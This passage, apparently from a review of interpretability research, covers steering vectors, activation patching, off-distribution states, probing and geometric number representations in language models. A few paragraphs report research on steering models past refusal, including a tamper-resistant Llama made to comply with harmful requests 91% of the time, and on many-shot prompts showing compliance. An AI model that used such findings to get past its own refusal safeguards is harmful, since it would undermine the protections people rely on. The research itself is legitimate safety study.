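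*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) generalises this argument. For small changes, adding a steering vector v with strength α shifts the output logits by approximately αJv, where the matrix J describes how the logits respond to the activation. If Jw = 0 for some nonzero vector w, then v and v + w have the same effect, so the output cannot identify a unique v. The argument requires the same w to satisfy Jw = 0 for every prompt tested. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the number of such directions from how activations vary across prompts, and acknowledge that the directions found this way may not be the ones that J maps to zero.

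They also made vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each trait, they compared the difference of means with the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the steered texts had similar trait scores from automatic classifiers, always differing by less than 0.27 standard deviations.

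Outputs with similar trait scores can still differ, however. When the researchers added a vector at right angles to v, Qwen's logits changed about as much as they had when v was first added (for formality, the distances were 40.9 and 43.7). The classifiers may not detect those changes. Two vectors would also score alike if neither affected the trait much.

Work on refusal gives stronger evidence that the direction is not unique. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that every model tested has cones, of up to five dimensions, in which all directions control refusal. Wang, Miehling and colleagues found several distinct directions that controlled refusals of harmful requests about equally well. Nadaf cites a more extreme case from 2024, in which Goldman-Wetzler and Turner found more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors that each made a model write code.

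Different vectors may still act through the same parts of the model. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, Cheng and colleagues compared a difference-of-means vector for refusal with two vectors trained by gradient descent. The vectors' cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, they searched for the circuit, or set of connections, that carried its effect to the output. About 10% of the connections after the steered layer recovered 85% of the effect, and smaller circuits overlapped by around 90% or more with larger ones from another vector. A circuit found with one vector also worked for the others, whereas random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect.

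These circuits explain how steering produces refusal, but the model may refuse differently without steering. Cheng and colleagues also froze the attention scores, which determine how much each position draws on the others, at their unsteered values. This reduced steering performance by only 8.83% across three models. The vector was already present at every position, so steering may not have required moving much of that information between positions, whereas an ordinary refusal has to start from the words of the request.

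### Do steered and prompted models reach the same state?

If a steering vector reproduced what a prompt does inside the model, that would be better evidence that it captures the model's own computation. Heyman and Vandeputte measured this by running the model on the same reply with and without an instruction such as one to be sycophantic, and recording how far the instruction moved each activation. They then compared this shift with the one that steering caused:

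relative error = ‖prompt shift − steering shift‖ / ‖prompt shift‖

A value of 0 means the two states match, and 1 means steering came no closer than doing nothing. If the prompt moves an activation by 1 in some direction and steering moves it by 3 in the same direction, the error is 2. Steering can easily overshoot like this because prompts strongly affected some tokens and barely affected others.

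In Llama-3.2-3B, steering at a single layer raised the error above 1 at that layer, meaning that the steered states were further from the prompted states than the unsteered states were. The error fell below 1 in later layers, which suggests that the model partly corrected the mismatch. Heyman and Vandeputte got much closer to the prompted states by steering every layer with token-specific strengths trained to imitate the prompt. From layer 10 on, the error was smaller than the difference between two prompts that asked for the same trait in different words.

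Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, searched for a prompt that would reproduce a steered state exactly, and proved that under certain assumptions one almost never exists. In three small models, their algorithm tried every token in the vocabulary, one position at a time. It recovered the original prompt from ordinary activations but failed at the first token when the activations were steered. The nearest match was usually the original prompt, which produced the unsteered reply.

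Mishra and colleagues also tried prompts that began with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama-3.2-1B often complied with a new request, much as it did under steering. Yet its activations were further from the steered ones than they had been with no examples. They conclude that the two methods work differently inside the model. But a long prompt also changes activations in many ways unrelated to refusal, which weakens the distance alone as evidence for this conclusion.

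*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) argues that both methods change how strongly the model believes in a concept, steering by shifting the starting belief and in-context examples by adding evidence. This could describe the outputs well even if the internal states differ, so the two papers are less opposed than they seem.

Mishra and colleagues attacked a Llama model trained to withstand tampering with its activations. Steering made it comply with harmful requests 91% of the time, but forcing its reply to begin with "Here" never did. In safety tests, success with a steering vector is therefore poor evidence that a user who can only type prompts would get the same result.

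### Control as a goal in its own right

Someone who wants a model to be less sycophantic may not care whether v is the model's own sycophancy variable. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should judge interpretability partly by what it enables people to do. They see value in exploratory work, but think practical tests help show that a finding is more than an artefact of the analysis. They ask that an intervention beat standard methods such as prompting and fine-tuning, work across settings, and leave the model's other abilities intact.

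Some steering methods now pass the first of these tests. On AxBench, a benchmark that scores steering from 0 to 2, Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer method scored 0.871 in Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 in Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. In the smaller model, the steered replies were noticeably less relevant to the question.

The formatting experiment also shows that controlling the output can conflict with staying faithful to the model's own states. In Phi-3-mini, the single-layer method achieved 62.8% compliance when trained only to make the desired reply more likely, but 29.3% when trained to reproduce the prompt's internal effects.

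Joshi and colleagues' objection to the pragmatists also applies to steering, since some steering vectors become miscalibrated on new kinds of input. Testing across settings, as Orgad and colleagues demand, partly addresses this objection, but no test set covers every situation. Knowing which variable a vector changes would help predict where it will stop working.

A probe can be useful without steering. Basu and colleagues suggest using theirs as a separate alarm that sends likely misses to a human reviewer. This would not require the model to use the information the probe reads, but the alarm would have to work on hazardous and benign messages from the same source.

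## Whether interventions create states the model never reaches by itself

An off-distribution state is an activation that an intervention produces but no ordinary input would. Mishra and colleagues, for example, could not find a prompt that reproduced their steered activations. Such states weaken the inference from an intervention to a mechanism, because later layers may respond to them differently than they do to any text. The risk is obvious in steering, where some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15, as Grant, Han and colleagues note in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Patching can also produce off-distribution states, even though it takes all its values from real runs.

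### Ordinary values in new combinations

Suppose a model's activations have two coordinates and always lie inside a circle of radius 1. Two ordinary runs produce (0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8). If a researcher patches the first coordinate of the first activation into the second, the result is (0.8, 0.8). Each value occurs in an ordinary run, but this point is √(0.8² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.13 from the centre, outside the circle, so the model never reaches it by itself.

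Grant and colleagues proved that patching coordinates between points in a region always gives another point in the region only if the region contains every combination of the values its coordinates can take. Among convex shapes, which have no holes or dents, only a box with sides parallel to the axes meets this condition. So wherever one coordinate limits the values another can take, some patch will violate that limit. Likewise, patching one attention head can create a combination of head outputs that no prompt produces.

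The proof doesn't establish how often this happens or how far activations stray, so Grant and colleagues measured three methods in language models:

- Mean-difference patching, which adds a difference-of-means vector. They repeated an earlier experiment on how a model links entities to their attributes.
- Sparse autoencoder reconstructions, which replace an activation with the autoencoder's approximation of it.
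- Boundless DAS, which swaps learned subspaces.

Grant and colleagues compared intervened and natural activations by earth mover's distance, roughly the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other. This distance was larger than the baseline distance between two sets of natural activations. They do not conclude that the methods are invalid, because the distance alone doesn't show whether later layers respond to the difference.

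Some researchers now check whether their interventions produce unusual activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that after steering, patching and noising in Gemma 3, activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. Those length ratios fall within the range for most pairs of natural activations (0.90 to 1.11). But most natural pairs had a cosine similarity of at least 0.997, so an activation could exceed 0.99 and still be unusual. When natural activations are all nearly parallel, cosine similarity mostly reflects what they have in common.

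### When the difference matters

Suppose the next layer uses only the sum of two coordinates. Changing (2, 1) to (5, −2) may create a combination the model never produces by itself, but the sum is still 3, so nothing downstream changes. The change lies in the layer's null-space, the set of changes that don't affect its result. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless, but only relative to the claim being tested. Someone studying how much the first coordinate contributes to the sum would now measure 5 instead of 2. A researcher who wants to show that a direction has no effect has to move activations along it.

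They call divergence pernicious when it wakes a hidden pathway, such as the dormant one that Makelov and colleagues described. Grant and colleagues' own example is a small network that reads an activation (a, b, c, d) with three units:

u1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
u2 = max(0, b − 0.5)
u3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network answers "class A" if the three units add up to more than zero, and "class B" otherwise. Each class has two ordinary activations. Subtracting the class B average from the class A average gives the vector v = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), which the researcher adds to the class B activations:

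| Activation | u1 | u2 | u3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, case 2: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, case 1: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, case 2: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, case 1, plus v: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, case 2, plus v: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both patches change the answer to A, so a researcher who looked only at the answers would count both as successes. But the patch in case 2 works through u1, which the network also uses for an ordinary class A activation, while the patch in case 1 works through u3, which is inactive for all four ordinary activations.

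Grant and colleagues point out that the effect in case 1 disappears if the researcher moves the patched activation to the nearest point between the two class A activations. They take this as confirmation that the off-distribution state caused the effect. But the same correction would also cancel the effect of the patch in case 2, which didn't use u3, because the nearest point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) in both cases. That point is the average of the two class A activations, and this network classifies it as B.

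A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, class C, with the score u3 + s − 1, where s is a signal from the context. If s is 0.8, class C scores −0.2 in an ordinary run, so the network doesn't choose it. After the case 1 patch, C scores 0.3 and the other two answers score 0.25 each, so the network answers C. If s is 0.5, the patched network still answers A and nothing seems wrong. Because nobody can test every context, Grant and colleagues recommend trying several and reporting any divergence outside the null-space.

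### Training interventions to stay near natural activations

Their remedy applies to learned subspaces. After a swap, the patched activation should represent particular values of the algorithm's variables. The researchers collect natural activations that have those values and average them to get a target. They then add a penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, to the usual training objective:

total loss = DAS loss + ε × (½‖h_new − h_target‖² − ½ cos(h_new, h_target))

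Here cos is cosine similarity and ε sets the weight of the penalty. In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, small values of ε brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing interchange intervention accuracy. Larger values reduced accuracy, which limits how natural the penalty can make the activations without that loss.

In a synthetic task with ten classes, Grant and colleagues trained subspaces on a version of the penalty alone. The earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was 99.9%, compared with 99.7% for ordinary DAS. These subspaces also worked better on classes outside the training set. Across 30 trained subspaces, the distance accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy on new classes. But the 30 subspaces came from three training objectives, so other differences between the objectives may explain part of that relationship.

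The target also depends on the hypothesis under test, because researchers use the algorithm's variables to decide which natural activations to average. They need examples of every combination of the variables' values, and Grant and colleagues had to generate extra examples for the language model. The penalty reduces both harmful and harmless divergence, and Grant and colleagues stress that a smaller distance does not guarantee that there are no hidden pathways.

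*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) provides evidence that distance from natural activations can be a misleading guide to harm. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four pretrained models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, and switching them off showed which successful interventions depended on them. In one task, the models chose between "he" and "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". Distance from the nearest natural activation identified the wrong-mechanism successes on this task with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46. That is worse than chance, so these successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, typical-looking change can change the decision through a planted pathway, while the genuine mechanism often needs a larger one.

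Checking later layers worked better. Liu and Chen forced neurons in those layers back into the range they have in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much support for the answer disappeared. This gave an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unnatural, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

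Liu and Chen also trained DAS in GPT-2 with a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers. On the pronoun task, with planted pathways that push neurons out of range, the penalty cut the share of successes that came mainly from those pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate also fell, from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not solve the problem when the researchers excluded the directions that carried the genuine signal, as at least 92% of the remaining successes still came from planted pathways.

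In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions relied on out-of-range neurons, which gives some support to Wu and colleagues' doubt that such effects are common in practice. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on subject-verb agreement showed signs of a wrong mechanism when the search excluded the most important directions. However, the same check caught 80–94% of the planted successes that pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that kept them in range. The low figures therefore rule out only hidden pathways that push neurons out of range.

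### Activation plateaus

Researchers have also looked for signs that an activation is natural in how the model responds to small changes to it. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated activations in GPT-2 small towards random directions while keeping their length fixed. When they started from a real activation, the model's predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. This flat region around a real activation is called an activation plateau. When they started from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the predictions began to change at once.

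A possible explanation is error correction. If a model packs more features into an activation than it has dimensions, the features interfere slightly, and later layers need to suppress that interference. But Heimersheim and Mendel concede that the explanation may be trivial, such as GPT-2 behaving oddly off distribution. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) report in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* that the regions become more sharply defined with further training and in larger models. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, traced the regions to the MLPs in GPT-2 Large. The regions vanished when they froze the MLPs' outputs, but not when they froze the attention layers' outputs.

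Shinkle and Heimersheim measured sensitivity by moving an activation in small steps from one prompt's value to another's and recording how far later activations moved at each step. They also computed the size of the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output number changes with each input number. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) uses the plateau-breaking angle, the smallest rotation that changes a late layer by more than a set amount.

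Low sensitivity can fail in both directions as a test of whether a patched activation is natural. Shinkle and Heimersheim found pairs of ordinary prompts with no plateau between them. Conversely, moving an activation a long way within the null-space has no effect, however unnatural the result.

Sensitivity also depends on the direction of the change. In six models, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that activations were less robust along likely feature directions, such as masculine to feminine, than along mixtures of two such directions. The difference is small. Their typical estimate implies that, for two equally sensitive directions, a change along an even mixture has to be about 5% larger to break the plateau.

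Different sensitivity tests can give different results for the same activations. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations from sparse autoencoder features. Moving a real activation towards one of these had almost the same effect as moving it towards another real activation. But the plateaus around the artificial activations, where small changes barely affect the output, were much weaker and similar to those around random vectors. Giglemiani and colleagues also warn that KL divergence can create the appearance of a plateau. It stayed flat and then rose sharply even when they changed the activation after the last layer, where nothing remained to correct errors.

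In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found that sensitivity at a single activation did not separate natural from synthetic activations in larger models, but two other measures did. The first, how much a layer lengthens the activation, gave an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997 at the best layer, depending on the model, even for synthetic activations with realistic means and covariances. The second, whether a barrier of high sensitivity lies between two activations, as it typically does for natural pairs, gave an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996. The synthetic activations came from random sampling or shuffling, so it is not yet known whether these measures can identify a harmful patch.

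Finlayson and colleagues suggest that steering works by moving an activation from one stable region to another. To test this, they adjusted the steering strength at each token so that an English activation landed in the neighbouring Chinese region. On web text, the model's top-ranked token was Chinese 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength. A steered activation can end up in a region that natural activations also occupy, but there may be no prompt that produces it.

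A correct answer does not show that an activation is natural. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) found noise levels at which models could identify which of two sentences had been disturbed and still answer easy questions about them perfectly.

### Why a causal test may need unnatural values

In causal modelling, an intervention sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of its usual causes, and that value need not occur naturally. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with their AND network, which outputs "true" when h1 + h2 − 1.8 is positive. For the input (false, true), h1 is −0.34 and h2 is 0.94, so the total is −1.2. Setting h1 to 1.34 raises the total to 0.48 and changes the output to "true". No input gives h1 a value above 0.94, but the experiment still correctly shows how the output depends on h1, because the network adds h1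 to the total in the same way whatever its value. The problem in Grant and colleagues' example is that u3 responds only beyond a threshold that ordinary activations never cross.

If two components always change together in ordinary runs, a researcher can learn which one matters only by changing one without the other, which creates a combination the model doesn't reach by itself. The joint patches that Kadu and colleagues propose can create such combinations deliberately. Biologists do something similar when they edit a single gene. However, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) warns, using gene editing as its example, that engineered interventions can mislead, and notes that other sciences often rely on correlational analyses. An unnatural patch is good evidence of what later layers would do with a given activation, but showing that they do the same thing in ordinary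 use takes further evidence.

Using only natural activations wouldn't solve the problem either, because a natural activation can be wrong for its context. The activation from "Tower" came from a real run, so its distance from natural activations is zero, but the patch put it in a sentence about the Colosseum. Geng and colleagues' context distortion is a similar problem for whole circuits. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) adds that a learned patch can activate a dormant pathway even though its change is never larger than the difference between the two natural activations.

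Even a researcher who patches in only ordinary values can be misled by signals that cancel out. Makelov and colleagues thought such cancellation possible but unlikely in GPT-2's MLP. In Grant and colleagues' example, a network computes h1 − h2 + ½h3 + ½h4 and chooses its answer by the sign. In ordinary runs h1 and h2 are always equal, so they cancel and only h3 and h4 affect the output. The activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Patching only h2 from the second into the first produces (1, 3, 1, 1), which gives −1, as in the second run. The patch seems to show that h2 carries the answer. Grant and colleagues also consider exact cancellation unlikely, but a researcher who suspected it could patch h1 and h2 together, which would leave the output at 1.

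## Testing whether a readable geometric structure is used

A ring of weekdays in a model's ordinary activations raises none of the worries about unnatural states, because nobody intervened to produce it. But finding the ring doesn't show that later layers respond to it. Researchers have four main ways to test whether they do:

- Remove the structure and see whether the behaviour fails, which tests whether the model depends on it.
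- Overwrite its coordinates, for example by moving an activation from Monday's point to Friday's, and see whether the answer changes as predicted. This tests whether later layers read the coordinates.
- Carry it into another task. If a structure found in one task controls the answers in another, the two tasks probably share a computation.
- Check that it is present at the layer and token position where the model does the computation. A structure that appears only afterwards cannot have contributed.

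### Removing what a probe can read

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses the grammatical information that probes find in it. They trained a linear probe to predict a property, such as part of speech, from the activations that BERT uses to predict words. They deleted the directions the probe relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did better than guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the edited activations. Because any large deletion can damage a model, they compared the result with that of deleting the same number of random directions.

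The intact model predicted about 94% of words correctly. These are the results for four of the six properties they tested:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the commonest label | Directions deleted | Word accuracy afterwards | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
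| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probe could detect both part of speech and the starts of phrases, but only deleting part of speech hurt the predictions. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations leaves only 30, and random deletion did almost as much damage. Across all six properties, probe accuracy did not predict how much damage the deletion would do.

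A deletion can also remove other information that correlates with the property. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues supplied the deleted labels explicitly and retrained the word-prediction step. Accuracy returned to roughly its original level or higher for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached 73.8%.

In these runs BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7% with nothing deleted, 56.9% after deleting the directions that encode where phrases start, and 57.5% after deleting random directions. Phrase boundaries may therefore matter slightly for guessing a hidden word. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may use the boundaries in earlier layers and only retain them at the end.

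### Why deleting one direction is not enough

Many later studies deleted only the single direction that a probe had found. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, illustrates the problem with an example in which an activation stores the same yes-or-no variable y twice, as (y, y). If the probe reads the first coordinate, deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y), which disables the probe, but a new probe can still read y from the second coordinate without any loss.

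Performance then collapses if later layers read the first copy, but does not change if they read the second. The variable is still available in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model depends on it.

Refitting a probe after deleting its direction shows what information remains. Jiang did this in small networks trained on three tasks: tracking whether a string has contained an odd number of 1s (parity), tracking the order of three objects as they are rearranged, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. The networks included transformers, older recurrent networks and Mamba, which carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. On bracket depth, the deletion reduced the model's accuracy by close to a third, although a new probe could still read the depth perfectly.

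Jiang therefore returned to the repeated deletion that Elazar and colleagues had used. Deleting one direction had removed at most 4.9% of the models' above-chance accuracy on parity and the reordering task. Repeated deletion removed 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and model, while deleting equally large random subspaces removed at most 3.9%. So structures that had looked irrelevant when only one direction was deleted lay in directions the models depended on.

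Even repeated deletion often left information behind, because Jiang capped it at 100 of the 128 dimensions. In one type of recurrent network trained on parity, a new probe still recovered the answer with 86% accuracy after deletion, although the model had lost 97% of its above-chance performance. This drop shows that the model needed the deleted directions, but not that it needed every form of the information. The reverse happened once, in a Mamba run where deleting 23 directions left a linear probe unable to recover parity but the model still solved the task. The model may have kept the information in a non-linear form, which this method does not remove.

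Patching also showed that deleting a single direction can miss a site that strongly affects the output. In a 130-million-parameter Mamba model fine-tuned on parity, deleting the probe's direction had no clear effect at any layer, but patching a clean activation into a corrupt run one layer before the end restored 97.5% of the logit gap. Consistent with the patching result, repeated deletion removed 89% of above-chance accuracy, compared with 1.3% for random directions. The high recovery from patching is not surprising with only one layer left to run, and it doesn't identify where the model computed parity.

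Deleting a single direction can still be informative when the question is about a particular structure. In the (y, y) example, a collapse after deleting the first coordinate correctly shows that later layers read that coordinate. Jiang also found that deleting random directions with similar variance did almost no damage, so the large drops were specific to the probe's direction. A null result is much weaker evidence that a direction is unused, because the model may be able to read either copy and need only one.

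### Information in the wrong place or at the wrong time

The layer where a probe is most accurate may not be the layer where deleting its direction does the most harm. In Pythia-160M fine-tuned on brackets, Jiang's probe was most accurate in the last layer (98.8%), but deleting its direction did the most harm four layers earlier, where performance fell by 30.2 percentage points. In the Mamba model, the probe was also most accurate in the last layer, but deletion there lowered performance by only 0.7 points, compared with 46.3 points four layers earlier. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to where a model uses information, though the deletion results don't locate the computation either, because they measure only sensitivity to one direction.

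Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probing with patching in a vision transformer, a model that cuts an image into square patches and treats each as a token. An extra token, called CLS, gathers information from the patches and supplies the final answer. They trained the model to count one to ten black shapes on a white background, which it did perfectly.

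A model counted the shapes in two images, one with shapes A and B and one with only A, and answered 2 and 1. Patching shape A's activation from the first image into the second changed the answer from 1 to 2 in the middle layers. Since A is in both images, its token must have contained information about the rest of the first image. Linear probes could read little about the total count from such tokens in those layers. In the final layers, they could read it with over 90% accuracy, but patching the tokens no longer changed the answer.

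The CLS token showed a similar mismatch. Probes read the count from it with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that object tokens are still sending information to CLS in the middle layers, which would overwrite the effect of an early patch. By the final layers, CLS no longer takes information from the object tokens, so their contents can no longer affect the answer.

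Part of the mismatch may arise because the probe test required the exact count, while the patching test only required the answer to move in the right direction. When Huang and Chang removed two of three shapes and patched in the remaining shape's token from the full image, the answer rose from 1 to 2 but never reached 3. A token with only a rough signal that there are more shapes could produce this result without containing a readable total. The evidence that late object tokens are inert is stronger, since the model gives its answer through CLS and those tokens have few layers left in which to affect it.

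Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, found something similar in LLaVA-Next, a language model that also accepts images. Linear probes could identify what an image showed from its tokens throughout the model. Yet setting all the image tokens to zero after layer 12 hardly affected the coherence of the model's descriptions. Coherence alone is a weak measure, since a coherent description can still be wrong, but steering the image tokens also had less effect in later layers. The image information needed for the descriptions had apparently reached the text tokens by then.

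They also tried steering with the difference between the model's representations of the words for two kinds of object. Adding this difference to the image tokens worked no better than adding a random vector, whereas adding a difference of means computed from images did change the descriptions. A direction with an obvious meaning in one part of a model may therefore not have that meaning in another.

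### Overwriting a point on a circle

Overwriting is a more demanding test than removal because it predicts a particular new answer. Engels and colleagues used it on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They intervened on the token that names the day, in four steps:

1. Find the five directions along which activations at this token vary most across the prompts (the top five principal components).
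2. Within these, train a linear probe that places the seven days evenly around a circle.
3. Choose a new day and calculate its point on the circle.
4. Set the activation's position on the circle to that point, and replace everything else in the activation with its average over all the prompts.

If Monday is day 0, day d lies at (cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)), which puts Monday at (1, 0) and Friday, day 4, at about (−0.90, −0.43). When the prompt asks for the day two days after Monday, moving the activation to Friday's point should change the model's answer from Wednesday to Sunday. The new value is computed entirely from the formula for the circle, with no activation taken from a Friday prompt, and the averaging removes other information that could identify the day.

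Engels and colleagues ran this test on all 49 combinations of a day and a number from one to seven, and on the 144 equivalent month prompts. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, overwriting the circle had almost as much effect as patching the whole activation from a real prompt with the new day. It usually had more effect than patching only the five principal components, but that comparison is not quite fair, because patching the components left the rest of the activation unchanged, and the rest could still identify the old day.

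They also moved the activation to a grid of points inside and outside the circle to find out which property of the circle matters. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle. Many of these points may never occur in ordinary use, and Gupta and colleagues doubt that the weekdays form a continuous ring. The test therefore shows how later layers respond to the angle, whether or not natural activations fill the circle.

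A plane found without a probe gave similar results. Engels and colleagues grouped similar features from a sparse autoencoder, and the features in one group trace out the days in order. At layer 8 of Mistral, overwriting a circle in this group's plane put the new answer ahead of the old one by 2.01 logits on average, compared with 2.58 for the probe's plane. When they applied both layer 8 planes at layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still gave a lead of 2.32 logits, while the probe's had no useful effect, apparently because the probe had fitted some details specific to layer 8.

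A model can arrange days and months in order around circles and still be unable to answer questions about them. GPT-2 has these circles, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions correctly. Mistral answered 31 and 125 correctly.

Even in the models where the intervention worked, it changed only the token that names the day. Later layers therefore get the day's identity from that plane, but they might then add the number by rotating around the circle or in some other way.

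### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) asked similar questions about ordinary sums of numbers below 100. They fitted the activation at a number a with nine quantities: a itself, and the sine and cosine of 2πa/T for periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call the resulting shape a generalized helix because it combines circular and linear motion.

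Each circle records a different fact about the number. On the circle with period 10, 27 and all other numbers ending in 7 lie seven tenths of the way round. The circle with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. The circle with period 100 shows roughly how large the number is.

To test the fit, they ran a sum such as a′ + b and replaced the activation at a′ with the helix's prediction for a. They then measured how much the logit of the right answer to a + b rose. The table gives the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, for four tasks:

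| Task | Real activation | Helix | Circles without the line | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix achieved 86% of the real activation's effect and did better than nine principal components, which are chosen to capture as much variation as possible. Most of the effect came from the circles. For division and multiplication, the principal components did better, so number activations contain something useful that the helix leaves out. The measure uses only the right answer's logit, so a patch that raised the logits of many answers at once could also score well.

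Two controls make it less likely that the helix worked only because it has many adjustable parameters. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and tested it on the rest, it still beat the principal components. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, the patch had no effect. They also found that deleting the helix's dimensions impaired addition about as much as deleting the whole activation. This is good evidence that later layers use those dimensions, but without refitting a probe we can't tell whether the number was still readable elsewhere.

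They propose that the model adds numbers by adding angles, a method earlier researchers called the Clock algorithm. For 27 + 64, the ones digits lie at 252 and 144 degrees on the circle with period 10. Their sum is 396 degrees, or 36 degrees after a full turn, which is the position of numbers that end in 1. The other circles work the same way, and together the circles identify 91.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the two numbers, a and b, to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for a + b, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. At some layers, this nine-part helix reproduced the effect of the last token's activation better than 27 principal components did.

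The model's mistakes also suggest that it uses the circles. Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Numbers that differ by 10 share a point on three of the four circles. Failing to carry a 1 would also make an answer 10 too low, but these errors were no more common in sums that required a carry.

The experiments give stronger evidence for the helix than for the algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two angles, and small transformers can use circular inputs in a different procedure, the Pizza algorithm. Their fit at the last token was also weaker in Llama-3.1-8B than in GPT-J, so they suspected that Llama uses a modified method.

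### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues applied all four kinds of test to Llama-3.1-8B, which arranges months in a circle. Their evidence suggests that the model answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 into February, rather than by moving halfway round the circle.

The model answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of them when the sum went past 12. If the calculation used a circle, four months after November should be no harder than four months after January. The drop suggests that the calculation uses January as a starting point.

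To find where the addition happens, they used distributed alignment search at the last token, learning separate subspaces for the starting month, the number to add and the answer. Swapping the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", for example, should produce December. The table shows how often swaps had the predicted effect just before and just after the MLP in layer 18, on prompts they had not used for training:

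| Task | Starting item, before the MLP | Number to add, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The success rate for changing the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points after this MLP. The model seems to combine the two inputs at this MLP and carry the result forward. In plain addition, the researchers could not separate the two numbers as cleanly, but the answer became available at the same place.

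The answer's circle appears reliably only in layers 22 to 25, well after this step, so the timing doesn't fit a calculation on the month circle. However, the search was limited to the five directions of greatest variation, so it could have missed an earlier circle.

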